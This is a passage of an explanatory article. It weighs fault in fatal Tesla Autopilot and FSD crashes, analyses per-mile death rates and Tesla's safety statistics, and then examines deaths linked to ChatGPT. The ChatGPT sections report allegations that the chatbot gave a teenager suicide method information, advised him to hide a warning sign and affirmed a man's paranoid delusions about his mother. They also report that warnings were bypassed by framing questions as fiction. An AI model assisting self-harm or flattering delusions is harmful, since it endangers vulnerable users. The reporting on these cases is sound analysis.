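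The NTSB also held California's agencies partly responsible for how badly Huang was hurt. A metal cushion should have absorbed some of the impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and nobody had repaired it. The damaged cushion didn't cause the crash, but Huang might have survived with a working one.

An attentive driver could probably have corrected the steering in six seconds, so Tesla's premise about attention holds again. Huang's family said he had complained that the car had veered towards the same barrier before. If so, he had a particular reason to watch the road there, which increases his share of the blame. But the fault would also have been repeatable, and Tesla had more reason than any one customer to find it.

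Huang's relatives sued in 2019, alleging that Autopilot had malfunctioned and that the car lacked a properly working automatic emergency brake (Fortune, 2019). Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury divided the fault among Huang, Tesla and the state.

### Naibel Benavides, Florida, 2019

A jury divided the fault for the death of Naibel Benavides, 22. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, near the end of a 100-mile commute home. He dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

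Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to go faster. According to Tesla, this overrode the cruise control, and the screen displayed the alert "Cruise control will not brake." McGee later testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely, and he accepted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

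- **Geofencing**, which uses the car's location to block a feature on unsuitable roads. It would have kept McGee from using Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for.
- **Camera monitoring**, which could have detected that he was looking down.
- **Automatic braking for objects outside the lane**, such as the parked Tahoe.

They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury decides whether the product was as safe as an ordinary buyer would expect in reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it decides whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether omitting that design made the product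 unsafe. Under both tests, the jury must judge the car by the technology of its time.

Tesla's best defence was that few cars in 2019 had geofencing or a camera to watch the driver. By the company's count, more than 70 models offered driver assistance, but only four had such a camera and only one had geofencing, the Cadillac CT6, whose system was hands-free. Tesla argued that no car on sale could have stopped in those conditions, and that cars designed to brake for objects outside their lane would also brake for dangers that did not exist. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that he drives a Model S and considers it the best car he has had.

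This is a serious argument about what buyers expected, but a weaker one about what Tesla could have done, because the Cadillac showed that a carmaker could build geofencing. An industry can also be slow to adopt a safeguard, and a jury can then learn little from the usual practice about whether the safeguard was reasonable.

Some of Tesla's other evidence helps both sides. The company stressed that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, which shows that he could have steered. It also shows that a driver could satisfy the monitoring system while groping for a phone. Tesla's system had locked McGee out before for keeping his hands off the wheel. Tesla's argument that a man this reckless would have ignored any safeguard is a guess, as is the plaintiffs' argument that a camera would have made him look up.

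### How the $243 million award was built up

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury awarded $129 million in compensation, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes only its 33 percent share. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant, and did not reduce them for McGee's fault.

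| Part of the award | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $242.6 million |

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* noted that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Punitive damages make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes, so the 33 percent of fault assigned to the company is a much better measure of how much the jury blamed it for the crash than the $243 million total. Neither figure shows which of the missing features persuaded the jurors.

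Tesla asked the court that month to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. Its objections to the punitive damages are probably stronger than its objections to the finding of fault. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argued that the cap should be based on the $42.6 million in compensation it owes, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensation, the limit would be about $387 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages.

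Tesla also cited *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages on what the company called a "materially identical" record. If a higher court agrees that punitive damages should be ruled out here too, Tesla could still owe the $42.6 million in compensatory damages.

Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had distracted the jury with Musk's predictions, other accidents and a false story of a cover-up. Before the trial, the court had rejected the claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reported. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Hanson Bridgett reported that the court had also called the plaintiffs "misleading" for taking statements out of context.

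In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal is backed by the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, and by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which warned that such verdicts will make manufacturers afraid to introduce new safety features. That could happen, but excusing manufacturers whenever a driver was reckless would give them less reason to guard against recklessness. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

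### Cases that Tesla won or settled

The Benavides verdict is atypical. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury found for Tesla in a suit by Justine Hsu, who said that Autopilot swerved her Model S into a median and injured her. That October, a jury in Riverside County, California, voted nine to three that Micah Lee's Model 3 had no manufacturing defect. Lee died after the car left a highway in 2019 and hit a tree. Tesla argued that he had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

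The Lee trial came almost two years before Benavides, although Marquette University Law School describes Benavides as the first fatal case of its kind to reach a jury. The results may have differed partly because Lee's side had to show that something went wrong with the steering, while the Benavides plaintiffs could argue that Autopilot worked as Tesla had designed it and that the design was the problem.

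Most cases never reach a verdict. Fortune (2025) reported that courts had dismissed many similar suits and that Tesla had settled others before trial. Tesla turned down an offer to settle Benavides for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury later awarded, and has since settled several other fatal cases. A settlement does not establish fault, because a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial, bad publicity or the risk of another large award. A dismissal does not always mean that a court examined and approved the design.

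### Katy, Texas, 2026

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Model 3 drove straight through a junction in Katy, Texas, where it should have turned right. It crossed a lawn and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, 44, told sheriff's deputies that he had been using Tesla's driver assistance. He said that while making a DoorDash delivery he changed the music and eventually "passed out", according to an arrest affidavit described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

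Four days later Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator. He added that the pedal was still down after the crash, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 15 July the NTSB confirmed from data recovered from the car that FSD had been engaged and that the driver had overridden it with the accelerator at 100 percent. The data also showed that the car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

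Butler's statement that he was using FSD and Tesla's statement that he had overridden it can therefore both be true. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) went further than the evidence when it stated in its headline that investigators had found a human was steering. The NTSB's preliminary findings concern the accelerator and do not establish who or what was steering.

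Court records contain more of the evidence against Butler. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reported that the accelerator was fully down within six seconds, that he did not brake and that investigators found no mechanical fault. He had also searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches suggest that Butler might press the accelerator to speed the car up, but they don't explain why anyone would press it fully while heading towards a house.

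Nobody has publicly explained yet why the driver pressed the accelerator. Tests found no alcohol or common street drugs and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. But a simple faint might leave no trace, and drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. Keeping the pedal down after the impact would fit either explanation but does not prove either.

Prosecutors have charged Butler with manslaughter. He had not entered a plea by 16 July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA is conducting its own special investigation. Avila's daughter and son-in-law have sued both Tesla and Butler. They allege that Tesla's design was defective and that the company failed to warn of the danger.

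### What pressing the accelerator does and does not settle

McGee and Butler each had a foot on the accelerator, and each car ran straight off the end of a road into a large stationary object.

| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot | FSD (Supervised) |
| Speed and limit | About 62 mph in a 45 mph zone | 73 mph in a 30 mph zone |
| Accelerator | Pressed enough to exceed Autopilot's limit | Pressed fully |
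| Driver's account | Looking for a dropped phone | Passed out |
| Was the system designed for that road? | No | Yes |
| Division of fault | Driver 67 percent, Tesla 33 percent | Not decided |

The jury in Benavides assigned Tesla a third of the fault even after hearing that McGee had overridden the cruise control. A driver can override one part of a system while relying on another, or while believing that the car will intervene before a collision. An override therefore shows how the driver used the pedal, but a court may still have to decide whether the design encouraged the mistake or should have limited the damage.

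Tesla nevertheless has a stronger defence in the Katy case than in McGee's. McGee was distracted and driving somewhat faster than Autopilot allowed, which is consistent with trusting the car too much. Flooring the accelerator on a residential street is much harder to explain that way. Avila's family also can't rely on the geofencing argument, because Tesla designed FSD for streets like hers.

Their better argument is probably about the last few seconds before the crash. According to Marquette University Law School, the Model S in Key Largo recognised that it was leaving the drivable road but neither warned McGee nor braked. The same may have happened in Katy. Tesla could argue in the Florida case that no 2019 car would have stopped. In the Katy case, it would have to show the same for a car built in 2025, when the technology had advanced.

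A car that overrides its driver's commands also carries risks, because drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to escape danger. The family would have to show that Tesla could have cut the power safely when the road ended, and that doing so would have saved Avila. The public evidence does not yet establish either point.

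## Crash and death rates per mile

Investigators and courts judge crashes one at a time. Even if they judged every crash correctly, their findings would not show whether more people die with driver assistance on than would have died without it. Answering that question requires the number of deaths per mile and a fair baseline to compare it with.

Monthly crash counts can rise even if the crash rate per mile doesn't. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, up from 135 in March, and Lambert called July the worst month on record. But Tesla customers' daily FSD mileage also rose, from about 14 million miles at the start of the year to about 29 million in late April, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). Growth of that size could explain much of the rise in crashes, although the dates don't quite match and the 236 crashes include some on Autopilot.

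### The calculation

The comparison that matters is:

Risk ratio = D ÷ (M × r)

D is the number of people who died in crashes with the system on, and M is the number of miles driven with it on. r is the number of deaths per mile there would have been with the same drivers, roads and cars but without the system, so M × r is the number of deaths expected over those miles without it. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that the system halves deaths, and a ratio of 2 would mean that it doubles them.

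Tesla's reports to NHTSA make D partly public, but they do not separate FSD from Autopilot. M is public for FSD because Tesla chooses to publish a running total. Researchers have to estimate r from other trips, because nobody can repeat the same trip with the system off. Most of the dispute over Tesla's safety claims is about how to make that estimate.

### Expected deaths at the US average

Tesla's running total of FSD miles passed 10 billion in early May 2026. Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant* reports 10,010,684,206 miles, including about 3.76 billion on city streets.

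The simplest choice for r is the national average. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). So:

10.01 billion miles ÷ 100 million × 1.10 = about 110 expected deaths

The choice of year changes this only a little. The answer is 119 with the 2024 rate of 1.19, given in NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), and 99 with the rate of 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates for the first quarter of 2026.

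The choice of death count changes the result enormously:

| Count | Deaths | Share of the 110 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Deaths, FSD only, November 2025 | 2 | 2% |
| Tesla Death, FSD only, October 2026 | 6 | 5% |
| Federal reports, Autopilot and FSD together, to 15 May 2026 | 57 | 52% |

Taken at face value, the death counts imply that FSD is either more than fifty times safer than average driving or about twice as safe, depending on which count is used. The two low counts are nearly useless for this comparison because they include a death only if somebody has publicly linked it to FSD specifically. The federal count matches the mileage total better because it runs to almost the same date and should include every US death under FSD that Tesla has reported.

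It also includes deaths under Autopilot, whose miles are not in the 10 billion, which makes FSD look worse than it was. But if the 57 are crashes rather than people, they would correspond to about 68 deaths, based on the number of deaths per fatal crash in the detailed part of NHTSA's Autopilot review, which is still well below 110.

The figures for July 2026 look less favorable. If drivers kept up their late-April pace, they covered about 900 million miles on FSD that month, and at the average rate about ten people would have died. Seven people died in four crashes with Autopilot or FSD on. But one month is far too short to judge by, since a single collision accounted for three of the seven deaths.

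### Why the average is a poor baseline

The national average covers every kind of road, vehicle and driver in the country, and FSD miles are not a random sample of those. Several of the differences make FSD look safer than it is:

- Drivers covered more than 6 billion of the 10 billion miles away from city streets, presumably for the most part on highways, where cars crash much less often per mile.
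- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old. Newer cars of every make have more features that prevent crashes.
- The national figure includes motorcyclists, teenagers in old cars and people driving home drunk. People who pay for FSD probably differ from the average driver in age and income, and they can switch it off when the road looks difficult.
- Tesla's mileage total is worldwide, while the federal reports cover only the United States. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier supporting its application for approval in Europe, the company lists China, Canada, Mexico, Australia and South Korea among the places where customers use FSD.
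- The federal file is missing some deaths.

Comparing the federal reports with the national average makes Tesla's death rate look too high by comparison whenever a crash involves more than one vehicle, because the reports include people who died in other vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 million miles and then collide, killing one person. The national method gives a rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, because the two cars drove 200 million miles in total. Counting deaths in crashes involving the first car, as the federal reports do for Teslas, gives a rate of 1, because that car drove only 100 million miles.

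Fifty-seven deaths in 10 billion miles is 0.57 per 100 million miles, about half the national rate. The fair baseline is the rate at which the same people, driving the same new cars on the same roads without FSD, would have died or killed others. If that rate is also about half the national rate, FSD's apparent advantage disappears. If it is lower, FSD increases deaths. A baseline that low is quite plausible for fairly new cars on highways. The calculation gives some reason to doubt that FSD is far more dangerous than average American driving, but it can't show that FSD saves lives.

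### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare per mile that a new system's death rate is hard to judge. If a system were exactly as deadly as the 2025 average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing no deaths in M miles would be e^(−rM), where r is that average rate. That chance falls to 5 percent at about 272 million miles. A company whose system has driven fewer miles than that without a death can't yet rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that the system is merely average.

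Measuring a death rate takes much more driving than ruling one out. The relative margin of error on a count of n independent events is roughly 1.96 ÷ √n, so estimating a death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the average rate, that many deaths would occur over about 8.7 billion miles.

FSD has passed both thresholds, so a shortage of miles is no longer the main problem. But Tesla replaces the software often, which limits the miles driven on each version. At the average rate, a version driven for 2 billion miles would have about 22 expected deaths, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 40 percent. More miles would narrow that margin, but they would not correct an unfair baseline or an incomplete count of deaths.

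### Tesla's claim of several-fold fewer crashes

Tesla counts "major collisions", crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, instead of deaths. These crashes are far more common than deaths, so their rate becomes stable after fewer miles. In May 2026 Tesla reported one major collision for every 5.3 million miles on FSD, about eight times the 660,000 miles per collision for typical US driving, according to Particle.news.

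Tesla executives have given different figures for how much safer FSD is. The finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer. The company's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated this at a meeting in November, where Musk used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes, or about one-seventh as many. Tesla had just stopped including Autopilot in the figure. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rare, so including it had raised the average distance between crashes.

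Tesla explains how it arrives at the figure for typical driving:

1. It takes the total miles that all vehicles in the United States drive in a year.
2. It divides them by an estimate of the vehicles involved in crashes bad enough that a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle. The estimate comes from a federal sample of police-reported crashes.
3. The federal data have no split between highways and other roads that matches Tesla's own, so it borrows the proportions from Teslas that people drive manually.

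Tesla's figure for the average American on a highway therefore depends partly on how Tesla owners drive.

### The objections

Reuters examined this method in a May 2026 investigation (republished by Carrier Management, 2026). Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed it for Reuters said it amounted to misleading marketing. In June, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated the main objections in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

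The most damaging objection is that Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag for its own cars, but for everyone else it counts crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the older tenfold comparison using airbag crashes on both sides, the advantage shrank to about threefold. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed. The same correction would reduce the newer eight-to-one ratio to a little under three to one.

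Tesla says it chose the tow-away sample because those crashes come closest in severity to its own major collisions. Of the two other federal databases it considered, one consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property, and the other covers only fatal crashes. That is a sensible reason to choose the sample, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every crash in it when the same data identify those in which airbags deployed. The senators suggested that Tesla may have deliberately picked the more flattering figure, but neither they nor Reuters produced evidence of a motive.

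Benedetti's correction did not fix the other problems with the comparison, such as the age of the cars, so he did not conclude that FSD is three times safer. Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who had criticised the Autopilot recall, said, "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car." Reuters did not estimate how much of the threefold advantage comes from age, which could account for most of it.

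The objection about timing is harder to weigh. Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver grabs the wheel to escape a mistake by FSD and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla would leave the crash out of its FSD figures. It would presumably count as manual driving instead, which would further favor FSD in the comparison with manually driven Teslas. But a 30-second window can include crashes that FSD didn't cause, so Tesla could best settle this by publishing the counts for both.

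Some of Tesla's choices work against it. Its total for US driving includes the miles of trucks and motorcycles, but the tow-away sample covers crashes of passenger vehicles, which makes the average American driver look a little safer. Tesla also points out that many ordinary crashes are never reported to police. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of crashes that injure someone.

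The gap in police reports can also mislead Tesla's critics. Sina Auto reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to February 2026, roughly four times the average rate for human drivers. Some of that difference may come from reporting, because a company has to report its robotaxis' crashes, while drivers often don't report minor ones.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) relied on a rise in reported airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance on. From January to September 2026 there were 414 such crashes away from highways, up 186 percent on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. But the post noted that the share of FSD miles away from highways had risen from 36 to 42 percent, which alone would raise the crash rate. If FSD crashed once every 10 million miles on highways and once every 4 million elsewhere,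 this shift would raise the overall rate by about 6 percent with no change in the software. That is much too small to explain why crashes more than doubled, which would take a large rise in mileage, a worse crash rate or both. Neither the rise in crashes nor the change in roads shows that FSD is less safe than a human driver.

### Tesla's answer and the regulators'

Tesla did not respond to Reuters's detailed questions. Its safety report, which was already online, says the estimate for US driving has limits and may be too high or too low. But Tesla calls the benefit "clear and undeniable" in the report because it also appears when the company compares its own cars with one another.

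When Reuters asked about the findings, NHTSA did not address them and referred questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. The FTC declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla by the time the investigation appeared.

The senators thought NHTSA should check the claims itself. They asked whether it had ever evaluated the statement that FSD is seven or ten times safer or requested the data behind it, and they wanted answers by 6 July 2026. They also urged NHTSA to make companies disclose miles driven, road types and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA never meant its crash file for comparing rates, so nobody in the federal government is checking the safety figure that Tesla uses to sell cars.

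### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla's best evidence is the comparison within its own fleet. It removes most of the problems with the national average, because both groups drive fairly new Teslas and the same equipment detects their crashes. Tesla also compares like roads with like. Its European dossier gives these results for major collisions on FSD, against Teslas that people drove manually with safety features such as automatic braking on:

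| Type of road | Fewer major collisions on FSD |
|---|---|
| Arterials (main through roads) | 69% |
| Urban collectors (streets that feed the main roads) | 50% |
| Local streets | 40% |

These differences amount to about 1.7 to 3.2 times fewer collisions, which is a large reduction but far below the 85 percent that Musk presented to shareholders. Tesla reports reductions of 71 to 90 percent only by comparing FSD with Teslas whose safety features were off or missing, which is a weak standard for a new car.

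The main remaining weakness is that drivers choose when to use FSD. If someone turns it off in heavy rain, or takes over before an awkward junction, the riskiest minutes of the trip count as manual driving. The dossier is more explicit about this than the public safety report. It states that Tesla cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are "observational associations" and should not be read as proof of cause. Drivers' choices could also make FSD look worse, if people turn it on when they are tired.

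The comparison also measures a driver and FSD together, which is the right measure for someone deciding whether to use FSD as Tesla instructs, with eyes on the road. It does not support Musk's remark, at the same shareholder meeting, that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while driving, because a low crash rate may depend on the driver paying attention.

Some of the dossier's other evidence is weaker than it sounds. Tesla reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles on FSD in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. By Tesla's baseline, an average American driver would have about 1.2 major collisions over that distance and a 30 percent chance of having none. The lack of minor collisions is stronger evidence because those happen more often, but Tesla's claim excludes any collision it blamed on something else.

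Fewer collisions do not necessarily mean proportionally fewer deaths. Tesla notes that the federal database of fatal crashes includes some in which no airbag went off and some that are hard to detect because of what the car hit. A car can kill a pedestrian in a crash that Tesla does not count as a major collision. In 2025, drivers in North America covered a little over 80 million miles using FSD on local streets, where pedestrians are most exposed. At the national death rate per mile, about one death would be expected over that distance, which is far too few for a useful comparison.

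Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its safety with that of human drivers more carefully than Tesla does. According to Carrier Management, it uses human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for road type and neighbourhood, applies the same measure of severity to both and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Its task is easier in one respect, because no driver decides when to hand over control. But Tesla could still let outside researchers see its crash data, which it keeps secret.

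### The people who did not die

At a Tesla event in September 2022, Musk argued that once a company believes automation reduces injuries and deaths, it has a moral obligation to release it, even though people will sue. He said the company would inevitably be blamed "because the people whose lives you saved don't know that their lives were saved", while the injured and the families of the dead know what happened (Krisher 2022, *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths*).

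He is right that deaths are recorded while prevented deaths are not. If FSD brakes for a child the driver had not seen, no police report records the death it prevented. A list of people who died with Autopilot on would grow even if the system prevented ten deaths for each one on the list. This is a good reason not to treat Altman's figure of more than 50 deaths as proof that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off the market.

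But the same fact makes the argument hard to use in Tesla's defence, because Musk cannot see the lives saved either. He can only infer them by comparing rates, with all the problems that involves. Tesla estimates that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, equal to almost nine in ten of the road deaths in 2025. That inference depends on sweeping assumptions. An FSD-equipped Tesla would have to replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and each would have to be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

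Musk's rule also depends on what the company "believes", and a company will tend to believe that the cars it sells are safe. A stricter version would require evidence that outsiders can check.

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety raised a different concern in the same report, that people outside the Teslas had "no choice in the matter". Four of the fatal crashes in the federal data released that October involved motorcycles. A calculation of net lives saved counts the deaths of people outside the Teslas the same as any others. Someone who thinks imposing a risk on a stranger is worse than leaving a driver with an existing one could accept that Autopilot saves lives overall and still object to how Tesla released it.

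## What it means to link a death to ChatGPT

Most of the nine chatbot-linked deaths in the post Musk shared are easy to identify, and several of the dead left disturbing chat logs. But when he shared it, no court or public agency had found that ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths.

### The nine deaths

The numbers probably come from *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, an article by Dupré that the news site Futurism published in November 2025. It counted nine publicly reported deaths, five of them suicides described in lawsuits. The post gave the same two numbers.

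Dupré described eight of the nine people and named three of them. The other five are those whose families had sued by then. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists their surnames and ages.

| Person | Age | Death | What linked it to ChatGPT by 20 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Suicide | Parents' lawsuit |
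| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Suicide | Lawsuit |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Suicide | Parents' lawsuit |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Suicide | Lawsuit |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Suicide | Lawsuit |
| Alex Taylor | 35 | Confrontation with police | News reports |
| Suzanne Adams | 83 | Killed by her son | News reports, then a lawsuit |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | 56 | Suicide after killing Adams | News reports, then a lawsuit |
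| Not identified | | | |

The ninth may be a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents later found that she had used ChatGPT as a therapist for months. But this is a guess, and a photo caption in Dupré's article gives the total as "at least eight". The article also misstates how Adams died.

No official finding links ChatGPT to any of the nine deaths. Medical examiners ruled Adams's death a homicide and Soelberg's a suicide, but those rulings did not address ChatGPT's role. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed four of the lawsuits together in November 2025, along with three for people who had survived. A complaint is one side's account, and these lawyers have a reason to present their clients' stories as a pattern. But they would struggle to invent the conversations, because OpenAI can check any quotation against its records.

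The count was also out of date. In early January 2026, news outlets reported the overdose of a California teenager who had asked ChatGPT about drugs, and about a week before Musk's post, a mother sued over the suicide of her 40-year-old son. Including those two deaths brings the count to at least 11 under the same loose rule. Musk and Altman each seem to have repeated an old figure that was, if anything, slightly low.

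News coverage of the teenager's death can also look like an official finding, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that classifies press reports about AI. OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) labels the story as "indirect causation of harm". The OECD based that label on journalists' reports and had not investigated the death itself.

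### Adam Raine

The fact-checking site PolitiFact used court records and transcripts from Adam Raine's family to report on his use of ChatGPT (Tuquero, 2025). Raine, a teenager in southern California, started using it regularly for homework help in September 2024. By March 2025, according to his family's complaint, he was spending about four hours a day on it. That month he wrote to it, "You're my only friend, to be honest". He died by suicide on 11 April.

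His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods when he asked, offered to help him write a note, and drew him away from his family. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT advised him not to leave it out.

The Raines blame decisions that OpenAI made before and during those months. They say the company shortened safety testing to release GPT-4o, the model their son used, and gave the model human-like features that encourage attachment. According to their complaint, OpenAI also instructed the model to assume that users meant well, which weakened its rule for sending suicidal people to crisis services. They allege that the company's monitoring system flagged their son's messages many times and that nobody acted.

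OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility. Its defence has several parts:

- He had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.
- He found information elsewhere, including on another AI platform.
- He got past warnings by saying that his questions were about a fictional character.
- ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.
- OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

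OpenAI also argues that the complaint quotes selectively. It has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either side's account of them.

His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. It could still have made a difference, since people already at risk may be the most affected by a bad reply. The 100 referrals are also compatible with the family's account. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline "while continuing the conversation doesn't interrupt harmful engagement".

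The argument from the terms of use is the weakest. It resembles Tesla's argument that drivers agreed to pay attention, and the rebuttal is again that the misuse was foreseeable. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to steer people towards help if they show signs of wanting to hurt themselves. It is unlikely to have done so unless it expected such people to use ChatGPT, whatever the terms said.

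On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together 12 lawsuits from around California, including the Raine case, under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (Superior Court of California, *Order re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all 12 until a single judge was assigned to run them. No verdict in the Raine case had appeared by early December 2026.

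### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, dead in the house they shared. Soelberg had killed her and then himself. Musk was almost certainly referring to this case when he wrote that ChatGPT had "convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide".

Part of the evidence is public because Soelberg posted many of his conversations online. ChatGPT told him that his risk of delusion was "near zero". It agreed with his claim that his mother had tried to drug him through the air vents of his car, and it told him that a restaurant receipt contained symbols connected with her and a demon. Soelberg chose which conversations to post, so they may not be typical, but they leave little doubt that ChatGPT repeatedly agreed with his delusions.

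They don't show what he would have done without ChatGPT. Police reports going back to late 2018, four years before its release, describe his alcohol problems, suicide threats and suicide attempts.

The estates of Soelberg and his mother, Adams, are suing OpenAI separately, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court later that month. She accuses OpenAI of rushing through or ignoring its own safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o, and of knowing the risk to mentally ill users.

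Lyons alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him. This claim is narrower than Musk's, because someone can believe this without acting on it. But she also claims that neither death would have happened without Soelberg's "relationship" with ChatGPT, which is close to what Musk wrote. Her complaint describes a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe", and OpenAI will probably use that phrase in its defence.

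In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit, arguing that the state case raised the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. According to Daily Journal (2026), the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. Seeborg pointed out that OpenAI may have known of one risk and not the other. A jury could therefore hold the company liable for only one of the deaths, even though both followed from the same conversations.

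The state case is among the 12 in the San Francisco proceeding. Neither case had produced a published verdict by early December.

### How a chatbot might contribute to a death

The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the California cases heard together partly because they blame the same design in each. In a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, they say ChatGPT stores intimate details in its memory, has human-like mannerisms, mirrors and affirms users' feelings, is always available, and gives replies that keep a conversation going. They argue that these features could harm someone in several ways, and the evidence is stronger for some of these ways than for others.

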